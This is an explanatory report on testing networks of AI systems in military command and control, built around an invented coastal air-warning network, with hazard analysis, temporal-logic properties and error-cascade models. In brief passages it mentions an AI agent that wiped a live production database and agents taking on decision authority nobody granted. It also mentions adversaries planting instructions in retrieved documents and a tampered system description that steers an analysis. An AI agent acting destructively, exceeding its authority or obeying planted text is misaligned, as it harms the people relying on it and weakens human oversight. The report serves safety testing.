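# Modelling, simulating and verifying networks of AI systems in command and control

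## What command and control networks are and where AI is entering them

Command and control, or C2, is the exercise of authority and direction over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that carry it out. A C2 network connects sensors, headquarters and fighting units. It carries information such as radar plots and intelligence reports to people with the authority to act on it, and carries their orders back. Armed forces are now placing AI systems at many points in these networks to merge sensor data, rank threats, draft plans and propose targets. One system's output often becomes another's input, so testing each system alone can miss faults that appear only when they run together.

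### Command, control and the decision cycle

Command means setting intent. For example, a brigade commander decides that a river crossing must stay open until nightfall and gives two battalions the job. Control means making adjustments to keep events in line with that intent. Staff officers track the battalions, notice that one is short of ammunition or that enemy armour has appeared upstream, and shift supplies, artillery or reserves in response. The two overlap in practice, and specialists still argue about how to define command and control (C2). *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the UK Ministry of Defence, uses the ministry's description of C2 as "a dynamic and adaptive socio-technical system configured to design and execute joint action". Under this description, anyone testing a C2 network is studying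 its people as well as its software, including the tired officer who skims an alert.

The usual model of decision-making in such a system is a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who drew on his experience of fighter combat. Observing means collecting information, and orienting means interpreting it in the light of training, experience and expectations. The action changes the situation, so the next cycle begins with new observations. Boyd's later diagrams added an arrow from orientation back to observation, because people's expectations influence where they look. An early mistake can therefore reinforce itself. If staff take an airliner for a bomber and point more sensors at it, they will interpret the new data expecting to see a bomber.

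Boyd argued that a side that completes the cycle faster, and understands the situation better, leaves its opponent reacting to circumstances that have already passed. Much of the military case for AI is that it would speed up this cycle.

### Terms

An *AI component* is one AI system in the network, such as an image classifier or a program that drafts plans. An *agent* is an AI component that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, memory or other agents. A *network of AI systems* consists of the AI components, the people who use them and the links between them, studied as one system.

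Some military writers call such a network an ensemble. The word can mislead because in machine learning an ensemble is normally a group of models that answer the same question, and the designer averages their predictions. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, whereas a chain of components doing different jobs can pass an error from one to the next. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, uses "ensembles of advanced AI models" to mean interacting systems, and the word has that meaning here.

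*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole network that tests of its separate parts do not show. Shanahan's definition is stricter, since it requires the outcome to be both unpredictable and absent from the programming. The broader definition is more useful to a tester, because behaviour that nobody could have foreseen from the parts may appear reliably when they are run together. The UK ministry's description of a "complex" system includes both emergence and non-linearity, meaning that small changes can have disproportionate effects on the whole.

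A *model* is a simplified description of a system, in equations, diagrams or code, that people can reason with. (People in AI also call trained programs models, as in "language model", but the meaning is usually clear from context.) A *simulation* runs a model forward in time. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* is checking that a model or simulation is close enough to reality for its intended use. A simulated radar could pass verification by meeting its specification but fail validation for studying a raid along a coast, because the specification left out echoes from the waves.

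### Where AI stands in 2026

The best-documented case is the US military's Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a tool for analysing and fusing sensor data to detect objects in real time. It now does much more, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Its users roughly doubled during 2026, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model,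 through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

Individual services are connecting their own systems. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform brings together more than 40 applications, and that soldiers spent days using it in staged combat. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported in October that Army planners had also "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of AI agents, including some in analyst roles.

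Agent Network is the programme closest to this report's subject. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" that the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set up in an AI strategy memo of 9 January. Its task is to develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Officials have since described the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

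The Department of War launched Agent Network in June. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies technology to orchestrate the agents. The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It did not say who would do the testing, what they would measure, or whether they would test the agents together or one at a time.

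That last omission matters because agents are spreading quickly. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an article on the news site Defense One, reports that a defence intelligence security official with no direct part in the programme said many offices were letting people build their own agents, and conceded that tracking how each one performed was a major challenge. If officials cannot easily track how each agent performs, they are some way from knowing how the agents behave in combination.

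Ender's Foundry, another of the seven projects, concerns simulation. The January memo defines it as accelerating "AI-enabled simulation capabilities", along with feedback loops that presumably connect simulation to development and operations, to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) added testing to its purposes. "AI-enabled simulation" may mean using AI to write scenarios or to play the enemy, as in the "Mindgame" tournament for which Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported plans in October. The tournament would pit service members against an AI-controlled opponent in fights involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The published descriptions do not commit Ender's Foundry to building a different kind of simulation, one for finding out how one's own network of AI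 components behaves.

Little is known about the projects' progress either. The memo called for first demonstrations of all seven within six months, by early July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Their account is slightly too sweeping, given the Agent Network announcement in June, but that announcement included no results from a demonstration or test.

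In *All Players*, a Defense Innovation Unit call for proposals with a deadline of 8 June 2026, the department stated that it "lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and iterate" its war plans at the scale and speed of modern conflict. It asked companies for simulators in which more than 100 players could share one synthetic battlespace. Most of the specification concerns cockpits, displays and data security for human aircrew, and little of it concerns simulating AI components, so the call is evidence of a shortage of large-scale simulation in general.

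Other countries are moving in the same direction. NATO's procurement agency bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The public record on China is thinner and largely second-hand. In a 2022 report to the US Congress, the Pentagon described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which the People's Liberation Army would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's military system and direct joint forces against them.

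### What proponents expect

Military planning is slow partly because staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling together data from old, incompatible computer systems before they can compare courses of action. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this in an account of Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI into operational and strategic planning. Proponents want machines to do this work so that people at headquarters have more time to think. Experience outside the armed forces partly supports them. Illia Pashkov, a software founder, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analyst work in an afternoon, but he also cited a company whose agent wiped a live production database.

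The other large hope is better awareness. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, an Institute for Security and Technology primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), predicts that AI will combine readings from different sensors, distinguish warheads from decoys, reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. In a nuclear crisis, fewer false alarms would benefit everyone. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, grants that better early warning and more consistent tracking could be stabilising, and sees further uses in arms-control verification and weapon safety.

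There is already substantial evidence that these systems speed up targeting. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Kane and Chaudhry put the first day's tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct or how often a person caught a wrong one, which a tester would also want to know.

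### Why the whole needs study

Saltini and colleagues give a deliberately simple example of how the parts of a nuclear command system depend on each other. Satellites and radars provide strategic warning, for instance of a missile launch. Decision-support systems combine that warning with intelligence reports and communications into a picture of the situation that commanders use to weigh their options. Targeting systems then use both the warning and the picture to update and re-rank targets. An AI component could improve any of these steps. But a false detection at the first step would reach targeting both directly and through the picture, and a person looking at the result might mistake the agreement between the two for confirmation.

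Shanahan argues that errors from a flawed model, or from an enemy's manipulation of one, can spread through connections of this kind, and that a minor error in one system can have disproportionate consequences elsewhere. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, adds to the danger under time pressure because people miss errors they would otherwise catch. The errors can also start outside nuclear systems. An image classifier in a conventional intelligence system, or a language model that helps write an assessment, may shape what a president sees, possibly without anyone in the room knowing that AI was involved. AI can therefore affect the information behind a launch decision even if it is kept out of the decision itself.

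Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration is under way. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, though he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems almost certain. Saltini and colleagues' primer partly relies on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear laboratories and officials, but these concern research and model evaluation rather than the use of AI in command. Stronger support comes from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who testified in 2025 that AI was central to modernising the nuclear command system, while insisting that humans would keep the final say. Shanahan's argument depends only on AI entering the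 neighbouring systems, so this disagreement does not affect it.

He claims that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the enterprise's systems, and many conventional networks feed into it. He calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", and wants detailed studies that map how AI in one place could influence decisions in another, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous. He doesn't survey existing simulations to support his claim about them, but it seems hard to dispute. A simulation that falls far short of the whole enterprise may still be useful if it is realistic enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a false track in one warning system can reach a commander's screen without anyone having checked it.

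The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had raised a similar concern in the context of ordinary weapons testing. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee that studied the Air Force concluded that testing must account for the "cascading effects of multiple AI-enabled systems interacting" across weapons, C2 and cyber networks. In the committee's view, existing test procedures did not carry over directly to software that learns from data and behaves probabilistically.

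The committee also sorted AI by how hard it is to test. An *element* is a single algorithm within a larger system, such as a route planner, and engineers can largely test it in isolation. An *independent system* combines elements behind a fixed interface. In a *joint cognitive system*, people and machines pass authority back and forth on a task that neither could complete alone. The committee considered this the hardest case because mismatches between human and machine are hard to anticipate and simulate. In 2023 the committee listed Project Maven as an independent system. Maven now looks closer to a joint cognitive system, because it contains language models and agents whose proposals officers question and act on.

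Current US policy adds a difficulty that the committee did not face. The January memo counts test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It requires that forces be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and that system architectures allow components to be swapped at commercial speed. Each swap changes the network, even if the new component scores better than the old one on every component test. A network that passed its tests in March may be running a different language model by May, and anyone relying on the March results needs a reason to think they still apply.

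## Describing the network and stating what must be shown

Anyone who wants to reuse March's test results in May needs a record of the components and links the network had in March, and of who or what could direct whom. This record also limits what testing can find, because nobody will plan a test of faults that travel along a link missing from it.

### The air-warning network

The air-warning network is an invented example, small enough to draw on one page. It watches a stretch of coast for approaching aircraft and consists of five AI components and one person.

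*Track fusion* combines detections from two fixed radars, a steerable radar and aircraft transponders into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position and speed. *Identification* labels every track friendly, civil, hostile or unknown and attaches a confidence. *Threat ranking* orders the tracks by danger and directs the steerable radar. *Response planning* is a language-model agent that drafts options, such as sending up two fighters or alerting a missile battery. *Commander's summary* uses the same language model to turn the planner's output into a map and a few sentences. These go to a screen at regional headquarters and to the *approver*, a duty officer who accepts, rejects or amends each option. The fighters and the battery act only on the approver's order.

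Birds, waves or unusual weather sometimes cause radars to report aircraft that aren't there. When later detections show that a track is false, fusion sends a correction down the chain to withdraw it, and every component that has used the track should drop it. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reports "a few false alarms and alerts" in nuclear command systems over 50 years, none of which led to a loss. A false alarm does little damage if the correction arrives before anyone has acted on it, so testing withdrawals is as important as testing detections.

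### Drawing the map

The analyst starts by listing the components and the people. For each AI component, the analyst records the version, the supplier, the underlying model, the tools it can call and any information it retains between tasks. The people include some who never sit at the console, such as the technician who updates the language model. That technician may change the network's behaviour more than the approver can.

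The analyst next records what each link carries, in what format, with what delay and with what authority. The network and the delays below are invented. Each delay runs from when the sender receives its input to when the receiver gets the result.

| Link | Content | Format | Longest permitted delay | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to fusion | Detections | Fixed fields | 5 s | Reports only |
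| Fusion to identification | Tracks and withdrawals | Fixed fields | 2 s | Creates and removes tracks |
| Identification to ranking | Labelled tracks | Fixed fields | 5 s | Sets the label that later components use |
| Ranking to steerable radar | Sector to search | Fixed fields | 3 s | Takes effect without approval |
| Ranking to planning | Ranked list with reasons | Fields and free text | 3 s | Decides which tracks get a plan |
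| Planning to summary | Response options | Free text | 20 s | Proposes only |
| Summary to screens | Map and short text | Graphics and free text | 25 s | None formally |
| Approver to forces | Order | Standard message | No limit | Commits forces |

A withdrawal must pass from fusion through identification, ranking, planning and summary to the screens, and the time limits along that route add up to 55 seconds. If every other component uses its full limit, a planner that overruns its limit by more than five seconds pushes the total past a minute.

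Format matters because a program can check fixed fields much more easily than free text. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that engineers normally specify an interface at design time, which gives testers something to test against. Between two agents, the interface consists of what the first agent writes during the run and how the second interprets it.

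The authority column should record what a message does in practice as well as what the rules allow. Threat ranking has no authority over weapons, but it largely determines what the approver hears about. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses its own sources has acquired a right to decide, often without anyone choosing to grant it.

Once the links are drawn, the analyst looks for loops. In one, ranking steers the radar, the radar feeds fusion, fusion feeds identification, and identification feeds ranking. Ranking therefore helps determine its own future inputs, much as expectations do in Boyd's account of human decision-making.

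The map should also show shared memory. The planner and the summary component both write to a running log that the next watch inherits. Richard and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at sea, where a system passes on its observations together with its inferences, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. In the air-warning network, a withdrawn track could remain in the log as a remark about "recent activity to the north".

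Components that share an underlying model can share its errors. The same language model produces the plan and the summary, so if it misinterprets an ambiguous phrase when planning, it may well do so again when summarising. The summary is therefore a weak check on the plan.

The last task is to draw the network's boundary. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise putting inside it the parts over which the designers have some control. The weather, the civil air traffic system and the neighbouring air-defence sector are outside, but their links to the network still belong on the drawing. If the air-warning network exchanges tracks with the neighbouring sector, a false track could go out, come back under a new number and look like independent confirmation. It could also come back after fusion has withdrawn it.

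The adversary is also drawn outside the boundary, with an arrow to every point it could reach. It can jam a radar or imitate a transponder. It may also be able to instruct an agent by planting text in a document the agent retrieves, because language models sometimes treat retrieved text as instructions.

Engineers can already describe much of this in SysML, a standard diagram language for complex systems. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use it to mark AI components, the messages before and after them, the limits on their outputs, and which tasks people do. Its worked example is a driverless ground vehicle with one added AI planner. The paper leaves combinations of several AI models to future research, so the notation has been tested less on networks like this one.

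### From the drawing to unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for working out how a system could cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. It rests on MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead, as planned, and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every part had worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

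In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For the air-warning network, one loss is the shooting down of an airliner. Two of the hazards are that a display shows an aircraft that does not exist (H-1) and that the displays omit one that does (H-2). The designers can work to prevent a false track, but they can't control whether an airliner is flying close to it.

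The second step is to draw the control structure, which is separate from the map of links. Downward arrows show who or what directs whom, and upward arrows show feedback. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) applied STPA to US missile defence in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, and they warn that nobody can produce the control structure by copying message names from interface documents. For example, threat ranking is in the middle of a chain on the map, but in the control structure it is above the steerable radar, which it directs, and it receives its feedback through fusion and identification.

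In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways, shown here for two actions in the air-warning network.

| How the action goes wrong | Ranking: "search this sector" | Fusion: "withdraw this track" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The radar never covers a sector from which an aircraft is approaching | A false track stays on the displays |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The radar turns to empty sea while a real track elsewhere needs confirming | A real aircraft disappears from the displays |
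| Too early, too late or out of order | The radar turns after the aircraft has left the sector | The withdrawal overtakes the message that created the track, so the receiver finds nothing to delete and then adds the track |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The radar moves on before fusion can confirm or reject the track | Not applicable, because a withdrawal is a single message |

(One could argue that a withdrawal is information rather than a command. Leveson and Thomas say that such misclassifications rarely affect the result, because the fourth step examines missing and delayed feedback anyway.)

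Each entry becomes a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. An example is "Track fusion does not provide the withdrawal when the sensors have shown a displayed track to be false [H-1]." The context must be the actual state of affairs, not the controller's model of it. Reversing the sentence gives a constraint, in this case that track fusion must provide the withdrawal in that context.

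In the missile-defence study, Pereira and colleagues applied this routine to a "fire enable" command in a fictional interceptor system. They found that omitting the command could not cause an accidental launch, but sending it out of order with "fire disable" could leave the launch station ready to fire when everyone thought it was safe.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why an unsafe action would occur. Often the controller's picture of the situation is wrong because feedback is false, late, misread or missing. For example, threat ranking might never point the radar at a sector, receive no reports from there as a result, and treat the sector as empty. To cover security, the analyst also asks whether an enemy could forge, block or alter each command or piece of feedback.

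Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others, at much lower cost. They wrote the STPA handbook, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) still treats cost as the main limit on STPA's use, and has language models do part of the analysis. It then applies STPA to that arrangement and finds new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

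Leveson and Thomas also call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". This claim covers the kinds of error, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps fit engineered parts well but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. An analyst can look for flaws in a hand-written ranking rule by reading it, but a trained ranking network has no such rule to read.

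STPA is a worst-case analysis that assigns no probabilities, and its control structure is not an executable model. It can show that a late withdrawal would be dangerous, but not how often one will occur. Its immediate use is to help decide what to measure. Richard and colleagues suggest using a sketch of the control structure to choose where testers should insert deliberate faults.

### How tested parts can form a faulty whole

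Richard and colleagues distinguish four ways a network can fail even though its parts have passed their tests. All four can occur in the air-warning network.

Some behaviour arises from the interaction between components. Suppose ranking sends the steerable radar to a sector with several uncertain tracks. The closer search picks up more echoes from the waves, and fusion turns some of them into new tracks. The sector then appears busier, so ranking keeps the radar there while an aircraft approaches unobserved from another direction. Both components worked correctly, since uncertain tracks should be investigated and what might be aircraft should be reported. A component test would miss the problem because the tester supplies fixed inputs, which breaks the feedback loop. Even a test of the whole network is hard to interpret. If the network observes different areas under different test conditions,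 the tester can't easily separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of observing different areas.

Valid outputs can also contradict each other. The planner proposes sending two fighters towards an unknown track, assuming the steerable radar will keep following it. Meanwhile, ranking moves the radar to a more urgent track. Each decision is sound on its own, but together they send the fighters towards a target that no sensor is following. Richard and colleagues describe a similar case in which separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection, each assuming different force positions and timings. They add that staff officers used to catch such mismatches in conversations with each other, which an orchestrating agent removes.

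An error can seem more certain as components pass it on. For example, fusion reports a possible aircraft from one weak detection. Identification labels it "unknown", with low confidence. Ranking puts it first because it is unknown and heading for the coast. The planner drafts an option to "intercept the inbound aircraft", and the summary tells the approver, as plain fact, that an aircraft is inbound and that interception is recommended. According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on the topology (which components send what to which others) than on the error itself. Experiments on groups of agents can test this claim. One possible remedy is to pass the uncertainty along with the data. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) explores information flow control, in which software enforces rules about which data may pass where. Such a rule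 could stop the summary from presenting a track as certain while the track carries a "single weak detection" label.

Finally, the connections between components also affect the system's behaviour. At present the summary component receives only the planner's output. If engineers also connected it to fusion, it could report that the "inbound aircraft" rested on one detection, or it might count two reports of that detection as two pieces of evidence. The five components would have the same test scores under either wiring. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, made reconfiguration a separate category of hazard in a study of missile defence. The evidence on agents is less settled. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the way engineers assembled a system mattered about as much as the choice of model, but they also cite a finding that seven of ten recent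 coordination designs reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A tester would have to measure that variation before attributing a difference in performance to the wiring.

### Turning worries into properties

A concern becomes testable when it is stated as a property, meaning a statement that is either true or false of any trajectory. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, decisions and actions in one run. For example, the concern that false alarms will linger becomes the property *a corrected false track disappears from every display within 60 seconds*.

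Temporal logic makes such statements exact. It is ordinary logic with added symbols for time, and Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way of stating what a program must do while it runs. **G** means "at every moment from now on", and **F** means "at some moment from now on". Later versions add clock times, so that **F**≤60 means "at some moment within the next 60 seconds". For every track *x* and every display *d*, the withdrawal property is:

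**G** ( withdrawn(*x*) → **F**≤60 **G** ¬shown(*x*, *d*) )

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever fusion withdraws track *x*, from some moment within the next 60 seconds display *d* never shows *x* again. Without the second **G**, a display could satisfy the formula by dropping the track for one screen refresh and then bringing it back.

Writing the formula forces several decisions that the English sentence hides:

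- *What counts as "shown"?* The map may be clear while the text still mentions "one aircraft inbound". The property has to cover both, so someone must write a rule for reading the text.
- *What is the same track?* If the false track returns from the neighbouring sector under a new number, a check on track numbers alone will miss it. A simulation can avoid the problem because it contains a record of where the real aircraft are.
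- *When does the clock start?* Here it starts when fusion sends the withdrawal. A network that never withdrew anything would therefore pass every time. A second property must require fusion to withdraw false tracks promptly, and a third must forbid it to withdraw real ones.
- *When does the run end?* If it ends 20 seconds after a withdrawal with the track still on a screen, the result is undecided, and the tester needs to let the run continue.

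Properties of this sort suit networks that contain language models, because a checker can follow the sequence of events even when the wording of a summary changes from run to run. The same check can be applied after someone replaces a model. Richard and colleagues note that this requires an explicit definition of the events. Part of the translation can be automated. In a thesis on software safety, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that turns STPA results into temporal logic.

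Because the components behave probabilistically, the requirement also needs a maximum violation rate. For the air-warning network, at most one mission in 10,000 may contain any violation. A mission here is an eight-hour watch with at least one withdrawal. If all watches counted and only one in a hundred included a withdrawal, the network could mishandle 1% of those and still meet the target. With three watches a day and a withdrawal on each, the target allows about one violation in nine years at a single site, or three or four a year across 30 sites. The officials who field the network must decide whether that is acceptable. They must also state which mix of missions the figure covers, because a rate measured in calm weather is little guide to the rate on a day of heavy jamming.

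The other worries can become properties in the same way. For the radar that stays too long in one place, the property is that no sector goes unsearched for more than 90 seconds. For the abandoned fighters, it is that while an approved plan depends on radar coverage of a track, the radar keeps that track in view or the approver receives a warning. For the growing authority of an error, it is that the summary never expresses more confidence in a track than identification assigned to it. One trajectory can't settle the worry about wiring, however, so the tester has to check the other properties again under each wiring the engineers may use.

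### Why "no harmful emergent behaviour" is not a test

DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. If that concern were written as a requirement that the network show "no harmful emergent behaviour", a tester could not check the log of a run against it.

The word "harmful" leaves open which losses count. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against using words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" when describing a hazard, because the description is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. The word "no" covers every mission and condition, for any length of time, so no number of successful runs could establish the claim.

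"Emergent" is the most awkward of the three terms because whether it applies depends on which tests someone has already run. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that tests of the parts do not show. Suppose a network keeps a false track on screen for five minutes. If component tests had not shown the cause, the fault is emergent. If a more thorough component test then reveals the cause, the fault is no longer emergent, although neither the network nor the false track has changed. Emergent behaviour can also be useful. Richard and colleagues observe that flexible joint problem-solving is a main reason for using several agents.

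The workable substitute is a list of specific properties, each traced to a hazard, with a rate and a stated range of conditions. The list will be incomplete, and a new component can make it more incomplete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies a possible mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model's capabilities as a hazard, which is a current concern when policy calls for new models within 30 days. A network could satisfy every listed property and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to list. Testers therefore also need to look through trajectories for behaviour that the list does not cover, and add a property whenever they find a new way to reach a hazard.

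## Mathematical models of how the network behaves

A property such as the 60-second limit on withdrawals applies to a single run. To learn how often a network will violate it, testers need many runs, and usually a simulation. Before anyone builds the simulation, a few formulas can show which quantities matter most and whether the network is close to a point where a small change would have a large effect. These formulas are too simple to predict a violation rate.

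### Error cascades

Suppose one component makes an error and *k* other components use its output. Each of them has probability *p* of adopting the error and passing it to *k* more. The first error produces *kp* further errors on average, these produce (*kp*)², and so on. While *kp* is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is:

1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + (*kp*)³ + … = 1 / (1 − *kp*)

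With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, the expected total is 2.5 errors. Raising *p* to 0.3 raises the total to 10. If *p* reaches one third, each error produces one more on average and the total is no longer finite. This model is called a branching process. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) applies it to connected networks, including power grids, and describes the same threshold. A cascade dies out if each event causes fewer than one new event on average, and may continue indefinitely if each causes more than one.

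Cascade sizes vary widely. At *p* = 0.3, about a third of errors go no further because all three receivers reject them (0.7³ = 0.34). The total has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 25, because many cascades stop almost at once and a few grow very large. A tester who ran 20 trials could easily see only small cascades.

The formula also assumes a large network. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) derives the same expression by assuming infinitely many parts, each of which passes on failures independently of the others. The air-warning network has only six participants, so it can't contain ten faulty ones. If errors can travel at most three steps, the sum stops early and the totals fall from 2.5 and 10 to 2.2 and 3.4. The formula further assumes that the network is a tree, in which no path leads back to its starting point. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution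 in metabolic networks* (2011) treats this as the method's limitation, since metabolic networks generally contain cycles. The air-warning network also contains a cycle, because ranking steers the radar that feeds it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a version for groups of language-model agents that allows loops. In each round, an agent adopts an error from any one upstream agent that holds it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

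βρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly the pattern of links multiplies a disturbance in each round. It is 0 for a one-way chain, 1 for a single loop, and *n* − 1 when each of *n* agents hears all the others. Leaving aside the shared log, the air-warning network has one loop, so ρ is 1. If its components adopt errors 30% of the time and drop them 40% of the time, an error in the loop shrinks by about a tenth each round. If they drop errors only 20% of the time, it grows by about a tenth.

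Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to experiments on four topologies. With their preferred formula, δ never exceeded 0.025, so the agents almost never dropped an error they had adopted. The fitted curves followed the data closely, but these were the same data used to fit β and δ. The match shows that the model can describe a cascade, but it remains unclear how well it would predict one in a new network.

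Errors can also travel through a network that is below the threshold. This is true of any one-way chain, where ρ is 0 and βρ therefore never exceeds δ. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 for their chain-like topology. At that rate, an error with a single chance to cross each link would get from track fusion to the commander's summary, four links away, 72% of the time.

A stronger test is to predict the whole network's behaviour from measurements of its individual agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same questions through groups of agents with and without an injected error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then combined these measurements with a matrix version of the sum above, *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ. Here *W* records how strongly a change in one agent's output alters the next agent's output, and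 *L* is the number of links on the longest path. The sum is finite because they treat each round of feedback as a separate step. Their predicted ranking of conditions by susceptibility had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. However, the scores measure how strongly the final output responds to an error, not how often the task fails. An analyst could use them to choose between two wirings of the air-warning network, but not to show that either one meets the limit of one violation in 10,000 missions.

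### Delayed corrections

The cascade models assume that a correction either happens in a round or doesn't. Real corrections take time to arrive, and a late one can make matters worse.

Suppose track fusion adjusts its detection threshold to keep the number of false tracks at an acceptable level. Let *x* be the gap between the actual level and the desired one. Fusion learns about the gap after a delay of *d* minutes and corrects it with strength *g*:

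d*x*/d*t* = −*g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

The gap closes over time only if *gd* is below π/2, or about 1.57. At *g* = 0.5 per minute, fusion works at a rate that would remove half the reported gap each minute, and the delay must be below 3.14 minutes for the gap to close. A two-minute delay makes *gd* 1.0 and the system settles, while a four-minute delay makes *gd* 2.0 and the corrections produce growing swings.

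At exactly that delay, the gap swings back and forth without growing or fading, and each full swing takes four times the delay, about 12.6 minutes. Because the information is a quarter of a swing old, fusion corrects hardest when the gap has already closed, which opens a gap in the opposite direction. The approver would see several minutes of clutter, then several minutes when real aircraft might be missing. Milder overshoot begins at a much shorter delay, once *gd* passes 1/e (about 0.37), which at this strength is 44 seconds.

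The condition depends on strength as well as delay, which complicates the argument that faster decisions are better. If the delay stays at two minutes and engineers double *g* to 1.0 so that fusion reacts faster, *gd* rises to 2.0 and a stable system becomes unstable. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) similarly criticises Boyd's observe–orient–decide–act (OODA) loop for omitting system delays and so putting too much emphasis on speed. The paper instead adopts Berndt Brehmer's version, the Dynamic OODA loop, which includes delays.

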